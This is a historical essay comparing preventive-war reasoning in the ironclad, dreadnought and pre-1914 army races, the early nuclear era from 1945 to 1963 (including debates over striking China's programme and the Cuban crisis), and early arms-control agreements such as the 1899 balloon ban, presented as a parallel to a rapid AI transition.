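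Breemer argues that technical opportunity drove the naval race more than strategic need did, though he describes the French programme of 1857 as a deliberate strategic choice, so the argument fits Britain better than France. He also notes that rapid change made a rival's strength harder to judge, which matters more for the risk of war. Navies could count each other's hulls when strength depended on the number of similar ships, but once quality could suddenly outweigh numbers, governments needed permanent intelligence services.

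The naval rivalry between Britain and France is the main case against a simple link between the speed of technological change and war. Naval technology changed faster than at any time in living memory and one side's fleet lost much of its value, yet peace held, largely because Britain could copy French advances and then overtake France. Warrior took about two and a half years to build, and ironclads of her kind stayed useful for longer than that. If the wooden steam battleship had been dominant for one year instead of ten, while shipyards worked at the same pace, a British copy would have been out of date at launch. French ships would have aged just as fast, so it is hard to say who would have gained, but Britain could not have relied on its usual response of copying and overtaking.

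### Britain and Germany, 1898 to 1914

Germany began to build a large battle fleet under the navy laws of 1898 and 1900, which Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of its naval office, had designed. In 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, which carried ten twelve-inch guns where most earlier battleships had four, and whose turbines made it about three knots faster. The ship made all existing battleships second-rate, and Britain had the most to lose because it owned far more of them than Germany did. Britain began with a lead of only one ship of the new type, so a rival with enough money and shipyards could hope to compete almost from the start.

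This seems to contradict Walker's policy with the Gloire. But American and Japanese designers were already working on battleships with more heavy guns, and Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, preferred to be first. Some historians dispute the older view that Fisher set out to revolutionize ship design, and some argue that until about 1906 the Admiralty worried more about France and Russia than about Germany.

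The table below gives the number of dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers (faster ships with similar guns and thinner armour) in each year's building programme, with approximate total spending on each navy. It leaves out three British ships that New Zealand, Australia and Malaya paid for.

| Financial year | British ships | German ships | British spending (£ million) | German spending (£ million) |
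|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1905–06 | 4 | 0 | 33 | 11 |
| 1906–07 | 3 | 2 | 31 | 12 |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 | 31 | 14 |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 16 |
| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 | 36 | 20 |
| 1910–11 | 5 | 4 | 40 | 21 |
| 1911–12 | 5 | 4 | 42 | 22 |
| 1912–13 | 4 | 2 | 45 | 23 |
| 1913–14 | 5 | 3 | 49 | 23 |

In 1908–09 Germany ordered twice as many dreadnoughts as Britain, and British ministers suspected that it was also secretly collecting guns and materials ahead of schedule. They warned Parliament that Germany might have as many as 17 dreadnoughts in service by the spring of 1912, but it had only nine by then. The scare led Britain to increase its programme to eight ships in 1909–10. It also shows how badly a government could misjudge its rival even when the weapons were enormous and took years to build.

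In a draft memo of February 1900, published in translation by the archive German History in Documents and Images (GHDI) as *The "Risk Fleet"*, German naval officials under Tirpitz reasoned that Germany could not win by raiding British trade, because Britain had too many ships and bases overseas. But Britain had no large army at home, so they argued that it could not risk losing its home fleet, and that a German fleet strong enough to threaten it would deter an attack. The officials expected German strength to rise from one-third of the British battle fleet to two-thirds. They thought Britain could not respond in full, because it had trouble finding crews and by 1920 would have to replace nearly three times the tonnage of the entire German fleet just to keep its own up to date.

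The plan was most dangerous halfway through, when the German fleet would be large enough to alarm Britain but still small enough to destroy. Tirpitz called this period the "danger zone". A fleet one-third as strong as Britain's was a small threat, and one two-thirds as strong would in theory deter an attack. In the terms of the bargaining models, Tirpitz was announcing a power shift years in advance to the state that stood to lose by it, and hoping that Britain would not attack before the shift was complete.

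In 1807 the Royal Navy attacked neutral Copenhagen and seized the Danish fleet so that Napoleon could not use it. German leaders later feared that Britain might do the same to Germany in a preventive attack, and *The Copenhagen Complex* (Steinberg, 1966) takes its title from this fear. The fear had some basis. Late in 1904 Fisher suggested to King Edward VII that the navy seize the German ships at Kiel, and newspapers close to Fisher called for something similar. In February 1905 a junior minister at the Admiralty said publicly that the navy would strike before the other side had time to read that war had been declared.

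The Admiralty's records contain no sign that anyone planned the Kiel attack, and Fisher may have wanted his threats to reach Berlin and discourage German leaders from risking war. The threats did reach Berlin, and Germany came close to planning an invasion of a neutral country in response. The Kaiser had his staffs consider seizing parts of Denmark to keep the British out of the Baltic, and he overruled his army chief, who did not want to spare the troops.

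The simplest explanation for why Britain never attacked is that it had an easier way to stay ahead. It could build more ships, as it did after 1909, and bring others home once it had settled its main quarrels with France and Russia. An attack would also have left the German army intact and free to turn on France. No surviving document sets out this calculation in full, but it fits what the government did. The Kiel idea also appalled Fisher's own political chief.

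The danger zone lasted longer than planned. Röhl (2014) recounts that in 1911–12 Tirpitz still thought the moment "as unfavourable as possible" for a confrontation and believed every extra year would help. He wanted to finish the fortified island of Heligoland, more dreadnoughts and submarines, and the widening of the Kiel Canal, which the new battleships were too large to use. By the count in the table, Germany's orders had reached three-quarters of Britain's by 1908–09 and stood at two-thirds by 1913–14. The German navy did not feel safe despite this apparent success for the plan of 1900, because Britain still had its older ships and was arming its newest ones with heavier guns.

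The Anglo-German naval race had cooled by 1914 but had not ended. German orders fell from four ships a year to two in 1912 and three in 1913, and relations improved somewhat during the Balkan crisis of 1912–13. But British naval spending was still rising, talks on limiting the fleets had failed, and no treaty like the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped their size. However, an essay by the historian Marc Trachtenberg in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) suggests that by 1914 Russia had replaced Britain as Germany's main enemy and the army had replaced the navy as its first concern.

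Scholars still dispute how much the naval race contributed to the war. Jack Snyder, a political scientist, argues in Good Authority's *Five lessons for China about 'peaceful rise' from 1914* (2014) that German naval expansion pushed Britain into an informal alliance with France and Russia, which left German leaders feeling surrounded. On this reading, the race helped cause the war by changing the alliances, not through the danger zone itself.

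### Germany and Russia, 1912 to 1914

The race on land involved much less new technology and depended mainly on conscripts, officers, money and railways. Russia recovered unusually quickly after losing a war to Japan and suffering a revolution in 1905. Germany passed a large army bill in 1913. France responded by lengthening military service, and Russia with what it called the Great Programme. The political scientist Jack Levy says the programme was to enlarge the Russian army by 40 per cent and its officer corps by 29 per cent by 1917 (in the round table *Beginning the Great War*, Levy, Mulligan and colleagues, 2014).

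These figures threatened the German war plan. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and under the Schlieffen Plan it would defeat France quickly, then turn east to meet the slower Russian army. New railways in Russian Poland, partly funded by French loans, were reducing the time available to defeat France. According to Levy, German leaders concluded that by 1917 they could no longer be confident of winning a two-front war.

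Many of them also doubted that Germany could keep up. The obstacle was more political than economic. Trachtenberg cites the historian Niall Ferguson's estimate that Germany spent only 3.5 per cent of its national income on defence just before the war, and Ferguson's view that it could have afforded more. But the German states and parties would not agree on the taxes, and the War Ministry rejected a request from Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, to expand the army further. In the spring of 1914 Moltke told the foreign secretary that Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies, but that in two or three years he would not know how to deal with them.

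Moltke had already argued for an early war on 8 December 1912, during a crisis over Serbia. The Kaiser had called his senior commanders together after learning that Britain would support France if Germany attacked it. Admiral Georg Alexander von Müller, who was present, described the meeting in his diary, which GHDI has published in translation as *The "War Council" (December 1912)*. According to Müller, Moltke said, "I consider a war inevitable—the sooner, the better." Tirpitz asked for a delay of a year and a half. Moltke answered that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would get worse in the meantime because Germany's opponents were arming faster.

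Some historians believed that Germany decided at this meeting to start a war in 1914. John Röhl, who discovered the evidence for the meeting, argues in the same round table that the leaders agreed to postpone a general war until they had passed the army bill and widened the Kiel Canal, and that they carried out this plan in 1914. Thomas Otte replies that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was not at the meeting, that no systematic preparation for war followed it, and that Germany did not coordinate its plans with Austria-Hungary even in July 1914. Trachtenberg reports that nearly all historians have now abandoned the idea that Germany decided on war in 1912. Even Fritz Fischer, who had done most to spread this idea, later denied having meant it.

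Müller's diary only partly supports each side. He wrote that the meeting had almost no results. Röhl complains that the first published edition cut the lines that followed, in which Müller criticised Moltke for wanting war soon without proposing an ultimatum that would bring it about. The missing lines show that a senior admiral was disappointed that no war began, but they also confirm that nobody at the meeting ordered one.

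The preventive motive is harder to dismiss in July 1914 itself. After a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austrian throne, Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia, knowing that Russia might intervene. Bethmann Hollweg said in 1918 that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war," and that the generals had told him Germany could still fight without being defeated, but would not be able to in two years. This was a politician's recollection after years of fighting, and some serious historians, including Otte, deny that he thought this way at the time. Many also believe that in early July German leaders hoped to confine the war to Austria-Hungary and Serbia. But a government that does not set out to start a great war can still accept the risk of one, partly because it would rather fight now than later.

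Germany's rivals may have had similar thoughts. In Jervis and colleagues, Trachtenberg points to General de Castelnau, the second-ranking officer in the French army, who wrote on 30 July that France would never have a better strategic opportunity. Dale Copeland, a political scientist, replies in the same forum that this comparison is misleading. He argues that France and Russia would have preferred peace and prepared to fight only when they believed a German attack was days away, which would make their motive closer to pre-emption. Stephen Schuker, a historian, objects that preventive thinking in France and Russia was mostly confined to soldiers with little political power. He also doubts the German case for preventive war, because German leaders had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. Jervis disagrees and finds the German fears reasonable.

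If all the continental powers thought 1914 was a good year to fight, bargaining models struggle to explain why, because delay cannot hurt both sides when they agree on how the balance between them is shifting. Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, treats this paradox as evidence of the limits of rational explanations for war. He suggests that each power partly misjudged its chances, because its officers overrated the benefits of attacking, and that each feared losing its ally later. The fear of losing an ally removes some of the paradox, since France might reasonably prefer to fight in 1914 with Russia committed than to face Germany alone later, even if Russia had good reason to wait until 1917. In Snyder and Levy (2015), *Everyone's Favorite Year for War—or Not?*, Levy challenged the claim that every power favoured 1914. Russia's reasons for waiting are the obvious difficulty for that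 claim.

Railways, barbed wire, machine guns and repeating rifles had given defenders a large and growing advantage, yet Europeans increasingly expected attackers to win, and to win quickly, as Van Evera (1984) describes. Most of these inventions had been around for decades. If armies could misread weapons that old, they would probably do worse with weapons only a year old.

Moltke's views are also hard to reconcile with the models because he wanted war soon despite expecting it to be terrible. In 1905 he had predicted that even a victorious war against France would leave the German people exhausted, and staff studies doubted that the Schlieffen Plan could destroy the French army. In Powell's model, a power shift never justifies a war that would destroy half of what is at stake. Moltke may have thought that defeat later would be worse, or he may not have been weighing the harm of war against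 its benefits consistently.

### Comparing the cases

Three conditions from the theory of preventive war help distinguish the cases: whether the state that feared decline expected it by a particular date, whether it had a workable way to attack first, and whether it believed it could catch up without fighting.

| Rivalry | State that feared decline | Dated deadline | Workable attack | Could it catch up? | Result |
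|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironclads | Britain | Vague, with warnings about the early 1860s | Possible at sea, but little reason to try | Yes, by 1864 | No war |
| Dreadnoughts | Britain | Blurred, because the danger zone kept moving | Possible at sea, no answer to the German army | Yes, by building more | No preventive attack |
| Armies | Germany | 1917 | A plan existed, though some of its planners doubted it | German leaders thought not | War in 1914 |

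The last condition probably matters most. Britain could respond to both naval challenges by paying for and building more ships, so it could wait without accepting permanent weakness. German leaders in 1914 believed that waiting would leave Germany permanently weaker. A firm date made this belief more dangerous because it let Moltke argue in terms of this year or next, whereas British alarm about German battleships had no obvious deadline.

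The pace of invention does not follow the same pattern. The ironclad race involved the most disruptive new technology but had the most peaceful outcome, while the land race, which involved the least, ended in the worst war Europe had yet seen. Levy notes that the four decades after 1871 were the longest peace among the European great powers in at least four centuries, even though navies were changing rapidly for most of that time. The dangerous rapid shift in power before 1914 came mainly from additional recruits and railways rather than from rapid technical progress.

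Three cases cannot show how much any of these conditions raises the chance of war. Historians study these races because they were dramatic or because a war followed, so the races are not a fair sample of periods of rapid change. The cases are also not independent, since the two German races overlapped, involved the same leaders and shared a single outcome in August 1914. That war also had causes largely unrelated to armaments, including the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and in Levy's view it is still unclear why war came in 1914 and not in an earlier crisis. If the archduke's driver had taken another road in Sarajevo, the Russian programme might have reached 1917 in peace, and historians might now cite the same German documents as evidence of a danger that passed.

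## Nuclear weapons and missiles, 1945 to 1963

Between 1945 and 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union went from the first atomic bombs to missiles that could cross an ocean in half an hour. The danger of war during this transition passed, and the two countries never went to war with each other. Destructive power has never grown so quickly before or since, which makes these years the closest historical parallel to the compressed transition that writers on AI have in mind.

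The table lists the main steps. A kiloton is the explosive power of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a thousand kilotons. The warhead counts are approximate totals for the end of each year, and the Soviet counts are Western estimates.

| Date | Event | Yield or range | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | Atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 15 and 21 kilotons | 2 | 0 |
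| August 1949 | First Soviet atomic test | 22 kilotons | 170 | 1 |
| November 1952 | First test of a full hydrogen bomb (American) | 10.4 megatons | 840 | 50 |
| August 1957 | First intercontinental missile flight (Soviet) | 6,000 km | 5,500 | 660 |
| November 1960 | First patrol of a Polaris missile submarine (American) | 2,200 km | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| October 1961 | Largest bomb ever tested (Soviet) | 50 megatons | 22,200 | 2,500 |
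| October 1962 | Cuban missile crisis | | 25,500 | 3,300 |

The hydrogen device of 1952 was about 700 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima seven years earlier. Military expectations changed just as fast. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The historian David Holloway notes that the Chiefs wrote this assumption into their next emergency war plan. A navy captain who attended a 1954 briefing by Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force, recorded his impression that two hours of bombing would leave almost the whole of Russia "a smoking, radiating ruin." MacKenzie quotes the captain's notes in *Nuclear War Planning and Strategies of Nuclear Coercion*.

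The dates of first tests make the change look somewhat faster than it was, because usable weapons took longer to field. The 1952 device weighed more than 60 tons, too heavy for any aircraft to carry. The missile of 1957 needed many hours of preparation on an open pad. Even so, doctrine lagged behind the technology. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) divides American strategy before 1964 into three phases: an "atomic blitz" until 1953, then "massive retaliation", then "flexible response" from 1961. An officer taught one of these at staff college would have had to unlearn it within a few years.

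### A wasting asset

The American monopoly lasted four years, much less than Washington had expected, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, a CIA paper still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb. American superiority lasted longer, but it was clear at the time that it would shrink, and this was an argument for using it soon. The historian Marc Trachtenberg called this superiority a "wasting asset" in the title of a 1988 article.

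*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows how far the idea of striking first spread among American officers. No defence could stop every bomber, so airmen concluded that the best protection was to destroy an enemy's bombers on the ground. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, held that an enemy who builds a force to destroy America has already committed an act of war. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended redefining aggression so that the United States could strike before a surprise attack. The Joint Chiefs bracketed those paragraphs of the board's report for President Truman's attention and did not try to discredit them.

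In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the country should accept even "the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace." Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview soon afterwards, and the air force chief removed him from his post. Truman later wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns against assuming that the memoirs reflect thinking in the late 1940s, when planners focused mainly on winning a war with an early atomic offensive and treated deterrence as a bonus.

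*NSC 68*, the policy paper that Paul Nitze's team at the State Department wrote in early 1950, gives the fullest official reasoning against preventive war. Nitze's team expected the Soviet Union to be capable of a devastating surprise attack within four or five years. Like the German generals before 1914, they had a date in mind, and they named 1954 as the year when the situation could become disastrous. They still rejected preventive war. They argued that an atomic offensive would do great damage but would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. A long war would follow, in which Western Europe would suffer terribly. An American surprise attack would also be "morally corrosive" at home, and the United States would lose the goodwill it needed to build a stable order afterwards.

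NSC 68, drafted by Paul Nitze's team, ruled out preventive war but allowed a pre-emptive attack if a Soviet blow was "on its way or about to be delivered." It added that modern weapons made landing the first blow increasingly valuable.

*NSC 68* proposed instead that the United States rearm fast enough to postpone the danger. This was more plausible for the United States in 1950 than for Germany in 1914. By the paper's figures, the United States spent 6 per cent of a national product of $255 billion on its forces, while the Soviet Union spent 14 per cent of about $65 billion. American leaders could believe that they would still be ahead in 1954 if they paid for it. Truman hesitated over the cost until the Korean War began in June, after which the defence budget roughly tripled.

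Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, finds NSC 68 less peaceful than its rejection of preventive war suggests. Its aim was to build a force so overwhelming that the Soviet Union would have to retreat, and Nitze spoke of "taking increased risks of general war." But the rearmament took two years to change the balance, and by then Truman's administration was about to leave office. This delay favoured peace. Trachtenberg's 1988 article also links the military balance to American behaviour in Korea, where leaders were cautious when they felt weak in the winter of 1950–51 and readier to threaten escalation by 1953.

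The temptation to wage preventive war was arguably greatest in 1953 and 1954, when the United States could devastate the Soviet Union and Soviet bombers could do much less in return. In the 1953 letter about the cost of deterrence that Powell cites, President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the most favourable moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real menace. The army chief, General Matthew Ridgway, objected that this was contrary to American principles. Eisenhower asked a meeting of officers what anyone would do with a victory that left starvation and ruin from the Elbe to Vladivostok. A national policy paper that December rejected preventive war outright.

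*NSC 68* had rejected a preventive attack on the Soviet Union partly because it found that one would not work. By 1954 that finding was out of date, but the United States still rejected preventive war, so moral objections and dread of the aftermath must have mattered in their own right. The expected destruction also discouraged war more than the number of bombs that could hit American cities would suggest. In the bargaining models, war stops being worthwhile once it destroys enough of what the sides are fighting over. Much of that was Western Europe, which Soviet forces could reach from the start.

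Scholars may still underrate how serious these discussions were. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper from the Pentagon's files, suggests that people repress such episodes partly because they do not want to "sully democracies with planning for the initiation of wars."

### Attacking China's programme

The question came back a decade later about China, a much weaker country. Levy, in *Preventive War*, writes that even a limited shift in power can provoke an attack if it crosses an important threshold, and that acquiring nuclear weapons is the clearest example. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified records to reconstruct how the United States considered stopping China from acquiring them.

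According to one adviser, President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to pressure China, including sabotage, a blockade, conventional air strikes and a single tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, a hawk, wrote in the covering memo that it would be "unrealistic to use overt military force" to make China accept a test ban, since China might sign and then break its word. Soviet help would improve the odds, but when Kennedy's envoy raised the matter in Moscow that July, the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, replied that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained, because whoever lacked them "was the one who shouted the loudest."

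In September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether anyone could really fly 300 to 500 men as far as the nuclear plant at Baotou without losing the aircraft. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same targets.

Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, wrote the most influential work against an attack. In a study of October 1963, he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the real balance of power in Asia. China would probably remain cautious because American forces could reach it, while its own forces could not reach the United States. In April 1964 he argued that an attack might miss undiscovered facilities and would delay the Chinese programme by perhaps four or five years. He also thought that China might retaliate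 against Taiwan or American bases, and would probably rebuild the programme underground.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that a Chinese nuclear test would be better than "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and he approved their recommendation the same day. They still wanted to sound out Moscow about joint action, but the Soviet ambassador showed no interest. Johnson was running as the peace candidate in an election seven weeks away, though Burr and Richelson doubt that anyone can tell how much this influenced the decision. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

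An attack would have relied on badly mistaken intelligence. American analysts assumed that China would use plutonium and that Baotou contained the reactor producing it. But Baotou processed uranium, and the bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. The analysts had photographs of Lanzhou, but they thought the building was too small to produce weapons-grade material, and Robert Johnson called it "possibly incompleteable". The plant had produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964. In August the CIA predicted that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year. On 15 October its scientists changed this to some time in the next six to eight months, and China tested the bomb the next day.

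A raid on Baotou alone would therefore have risked a war while leaving the key plant untouched. The political forecast, by contrast, was too pessimistic, since the bomb did not make China the menace Kennedy had feared. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* argues that American responses to the spread of nuclear weapons have generally been out of proportion to the danger.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

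American estimates of Soviet forces in the 1950s also tended to be too high. At an air show near Moscow in July 1955, foreign observers counted 28 long-range bombers of a new type. By the usual account there were only 18, some of which had circled out of sight and flown past again. American analysts also overestimated how fast Soviet factories were building the bombers. In 1957 the Soviet missile test and the launch of the satellite Sputnik set off a second, larger scare.

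| American estimate | Number | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet long-range bombers by about 1960, as projected in 1955–56 | 500 to 800 | Fewer than 200 |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles by about 1962, as projected in 1957–58 | 500 | A few dozen |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles in place, June 1961 | 50 to 100 | About 4 |
| The same, September 1961 | 10 to 25 | About 4 |

Aerial photography slowly corrected both errors. The U-2 spy plane first flew over the Soviet Union in July 1956 and found far fewer bombers than expected. But the flights covered only part of the country, which made missiles harder to rule out, and Eisenhower could not publish the pictures without admitting to the flights. The first successful CORONA reconnaissance satellite, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. Burr and Richelson count two successful CORONA missions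 before December 1960 and 24 between January 1961 and June 1963.

The missile gap was largely a mistake about how many missiles the Soviet Union had deployed. Many Americans assumed that because the Soviet Union had tested a missile first, it would also deploy missiles first, but Soviet leaders had found their first missile too cumbersome and preferred to wait for a better one. Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. His bluff backfired when Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, expanded the American missile programmes the next year. By 1962 there was a real gap in America's favour.

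The Soviet government also misread the United States. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found a June 1960 report in the Soviet archives in which the KGB told Khrushchev that Pentagon leaders wanted war as soon as possible, before Soviet missiles removed the American advantage. The KGB was wrong about American policy, but some American officers had been recommending such a war for years.

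In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy defence secretary, ended Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet nuclear strength by announcing that, even after a Soviet surprise attack, the United States could hit back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first.

### Cuba, October 1962

Seven months later Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. He wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion and to remedy Soviet weakness quickly. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory, but many with shorter ranges. The plan called for 40 launchers, which would have roughly doubled the number of missiles he could aim at American targets. The United States had recently installed 15 comparable missiles in Turkey.

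Khrushchev tried to place the missiles in Cuba secretly, as Debs and Monteiro's model would predict. The CIA advised on 19 September that such a move was unlikely. A U-2 photographed the sites on 14 October, while they were still under construction. Several of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the missiles before they were ready to fire, which was preventive reasoning with a deadline only days away. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, doubted that the missiles changed the military balance much, and Kennedy chose a naval blockade. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles on 28 October in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

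An invasion of Cuba would have been far more dangerous than the Americans knew. They believed about 10,000 Soviet troops were on the island, but there were over 40,000, with around a hundred short-range nuclear weapons. McNamara learned about those weapons thirty years later.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, several incidents could have started a war that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted. On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba without permission from Moscow. The same day another U-2 strayed over Siberia, and the American fighters that took off to protect it carried nuclear-armed missiles. American destroyers also dropped practice depth charges near Vasily Arkhipov's submarine to force it to the surface. Accounts of how close its captain came to using his nuclear torpedo disagree, and they depend mainly on later recollections.

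Some of the other incidents had more to do with new equipment. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, describes many of them. During the crisis, crews at Malmstrom air base in Montana rushed the first Minuteman missiles into service before the second launch centre, meant to guard against an unauthorised launch, was ready. On 28 October, operators of a radar in New Jersey that the air force had hastily turned towards Cuba reported a missile heading for Florida. It was a false alarm, caused by a satellite coming into view while they were running a test tape. These two cases are the best evidence from the crisis for the claim about speed, because both systems were in service before anyone had worked out how to run them safely.

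### How late the safeguards came

Three safeguards that people now associate with nuclear deterrence arrived towards the end of the period.

| Safeguard | Date | Years after Hiroshima | Years after the first Soviet test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile submarines that could survive a first strike | First American patrol, November 1960 | 15 | 11 |
| Coded locks on American warheads in Europe | Kennedy's order, June 1962 | 17 | 13 |
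| Moscow–Washington hotline | In service, August 1963 | 18 | 14 |

In some ways, the dates make the record look better than it was. The Soviet Union had no comparable submarine force until the late 1960s. Most American bombers and land-based missiles had no coded locks until the 1970s, and the navy's submarine missiles never had them during the Cold War.

The United States gave up one early safeguard as delivery became faster. Under Truman, a civilian agency kept the nuclear cores of most bombs away from the military so that nobody could use one on impulse. This seemed too slow when war might come with little warning, so Eisenhower began handing complete weapons to the armed forces in 1953. Later designs sealed the core inside the bomb. For most of a decade, thousands of American weapons had neither separate cores nor locks.

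The safeguards took much less time to create than to decide on, and most of the delay came before anyone with authority thought the problem urgent. The navy started Polaris as a separate programme at the end of 1956 and had a submarine on patrol four years later. Kennedy ordered the locks on nuclear weapons about eighteen months after members of Congress returned alarmed from an inspection of bases in Europe. During the Cuban crisis, some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and the hotline was working ten months later.

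This makes it hard to say what compressing the timeline would have done. If intercontinental missiles had taken a tenth as long to arrive and the hotline had still taken eighteen years, the world would have spent nearly seventeen years with such missiles and no hotline, compared with six in reality. But a frightening crisis would presumably have come sooner too, and governments might have reacted to it. They could not have shortened the four years of engineering and shipbuilding behind the first missile submarine nearly as much.

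### Deterrence, luck or ambiguity

Deterrence arguably worked almost from the beginning of this period, though the case is stronger for 1962 than for the late 1940s. In 1962 Kennedy had nearly eight times as many warheads as Khrushchev and still preferred a blockade and a secret trade to an attack, because even a few Soviet bombs on American cities would have been a catastrophe. Soviet leaders drew a similar lesson. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control* recounts that in 1963 they admonished the Chinese Communists that "The atomic bomb does not respect the class principle." In the late 1940s, however, the Soviet Union had no means of nuclear retaliation, so American restraint has to be explained more by the threat to Western Europe and by American scruples.

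Others give more credit to luck. Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state and one of Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban crisis, later attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck." The near misses partly support him, because they show that commanders and machines could act outside their leaders' control. But most would have led to war only after several further failures, and nobody knows how likely those were.

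Another possibility is that uncertainty about the other side's weapons and intentions did more harm than the speed of technological change, though the timing of the Cuban missile crisis counts against this. Neither side knew what the other had, and each at times suspected the other of planning to attack. On this view, satellites made the world safer by letting the superpowers count each other's missiles, even while the technology kept changing. But satellites had settled the question of who had more missiles by September 1961, and the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War came a year later. Clearer information calmed the Americans but exposed Soviet weakness, which helped push Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba.

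Trachtenberg gives weapons a smaller role. He argues that the division of Europe was stable in principle, since neither superpower would risk war to take the other's half. In his view, the real danger lay in Germany, because the Soviet Union might feel it had to act if West Germany became too strong and too independent. The Soviet foreign minister called this "problem number one" in 1963. If Trachtenberg is right, a settlement over Germany would have done more for peace than slower weapons research. But nuclear technology was also part of the German problem, because Soviet leaders' greatest fear was a West German bomb.

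Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, describes a tension between policymakers, who want lessons from the past, and good historians, who embrace uncertainty and context. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) adds that neither the leading theories nor the leading histories fully explain the important choices American leaders made about nuclear weapons. There is even less evidence to explain why a nuclear war did not happen.

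The case proves that a very fast and very large shift in military power need not lead to preventive war, even when the declining side has a nuclear monopoly and officers urging it to strike. It is much weaker evidence about how likely war was. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war was 5 per cent in each of the fourteen years between the first Soviet test and the hotline. The chance of avoiding war throughout would still have been about 49 per cent (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). At a yearly risk of 1 per cent it would have been 87 per cent, and at 20 per cent only 4 per cent. The record therefore counts against a yearly risk as high as 20 per cent, but it is little help in distinguishing 1 per cent from 5. The real risk also varied, and much of it may have fallen within the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962.

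## Arms agreements and safeguards made while weapons were changing

By the end of 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had a hotline and the first missile submarines, but they did not agree on how many nuclear weapons each could build until 1972. Countries had also tried earlier to restrict weapons that were still developing, with an 1899 ban on bombing from balloons and a 1922 treaty on battleships.

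Aschenbrenner doubts that such agreements can last. In *Situational Awareness* he argues that arms control was stable in the 1980s because each superpower still had thousands of warheads, so a secret crash programme would not have overturned the balance. When states have very few weapons, or technology is changing fast, he thinks a state that breaks an agreement can quickly overtake those that comply. He calls this "breakout", and he cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a case where disarmament reduced stability.

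### The balloon ban of 1899

Russia put a ban on dropping projectiles from balloons on the programme of the first Hague Peace Conference. Armies had made little use of balloons, but lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899* notes that there was much speculation about future aircraft. The delegates at first favoured a permanent ban, but Captain William Crozier, an American delegate, persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that the balloons of the day could not hit a chosen target, but that a steerable craft might one day strike at a decisive point and shorten a war.

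The ICRC's *Declaration (IV,1)* bound its signatories only in wars with each other. It included no inspections and hardly needed any, because it banned the use of a weapon, not its possession, and the bombing of a city cannot be hidden. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists the ban as in force from 4 September 1900 to 4 September 1905. Russia and Japan, which had both accepted it, fought a war during those years, but neither had an aircraft worth using as a bomber.

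In 1907 a second conference renewed the ban on discharging projectiles and explosives from balloons. According to *Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1915), the renewal was to run until the close of a third conference, which never met. Britain and the United States signed, but Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not. In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped small bombs on Ottoman troops in Libya.

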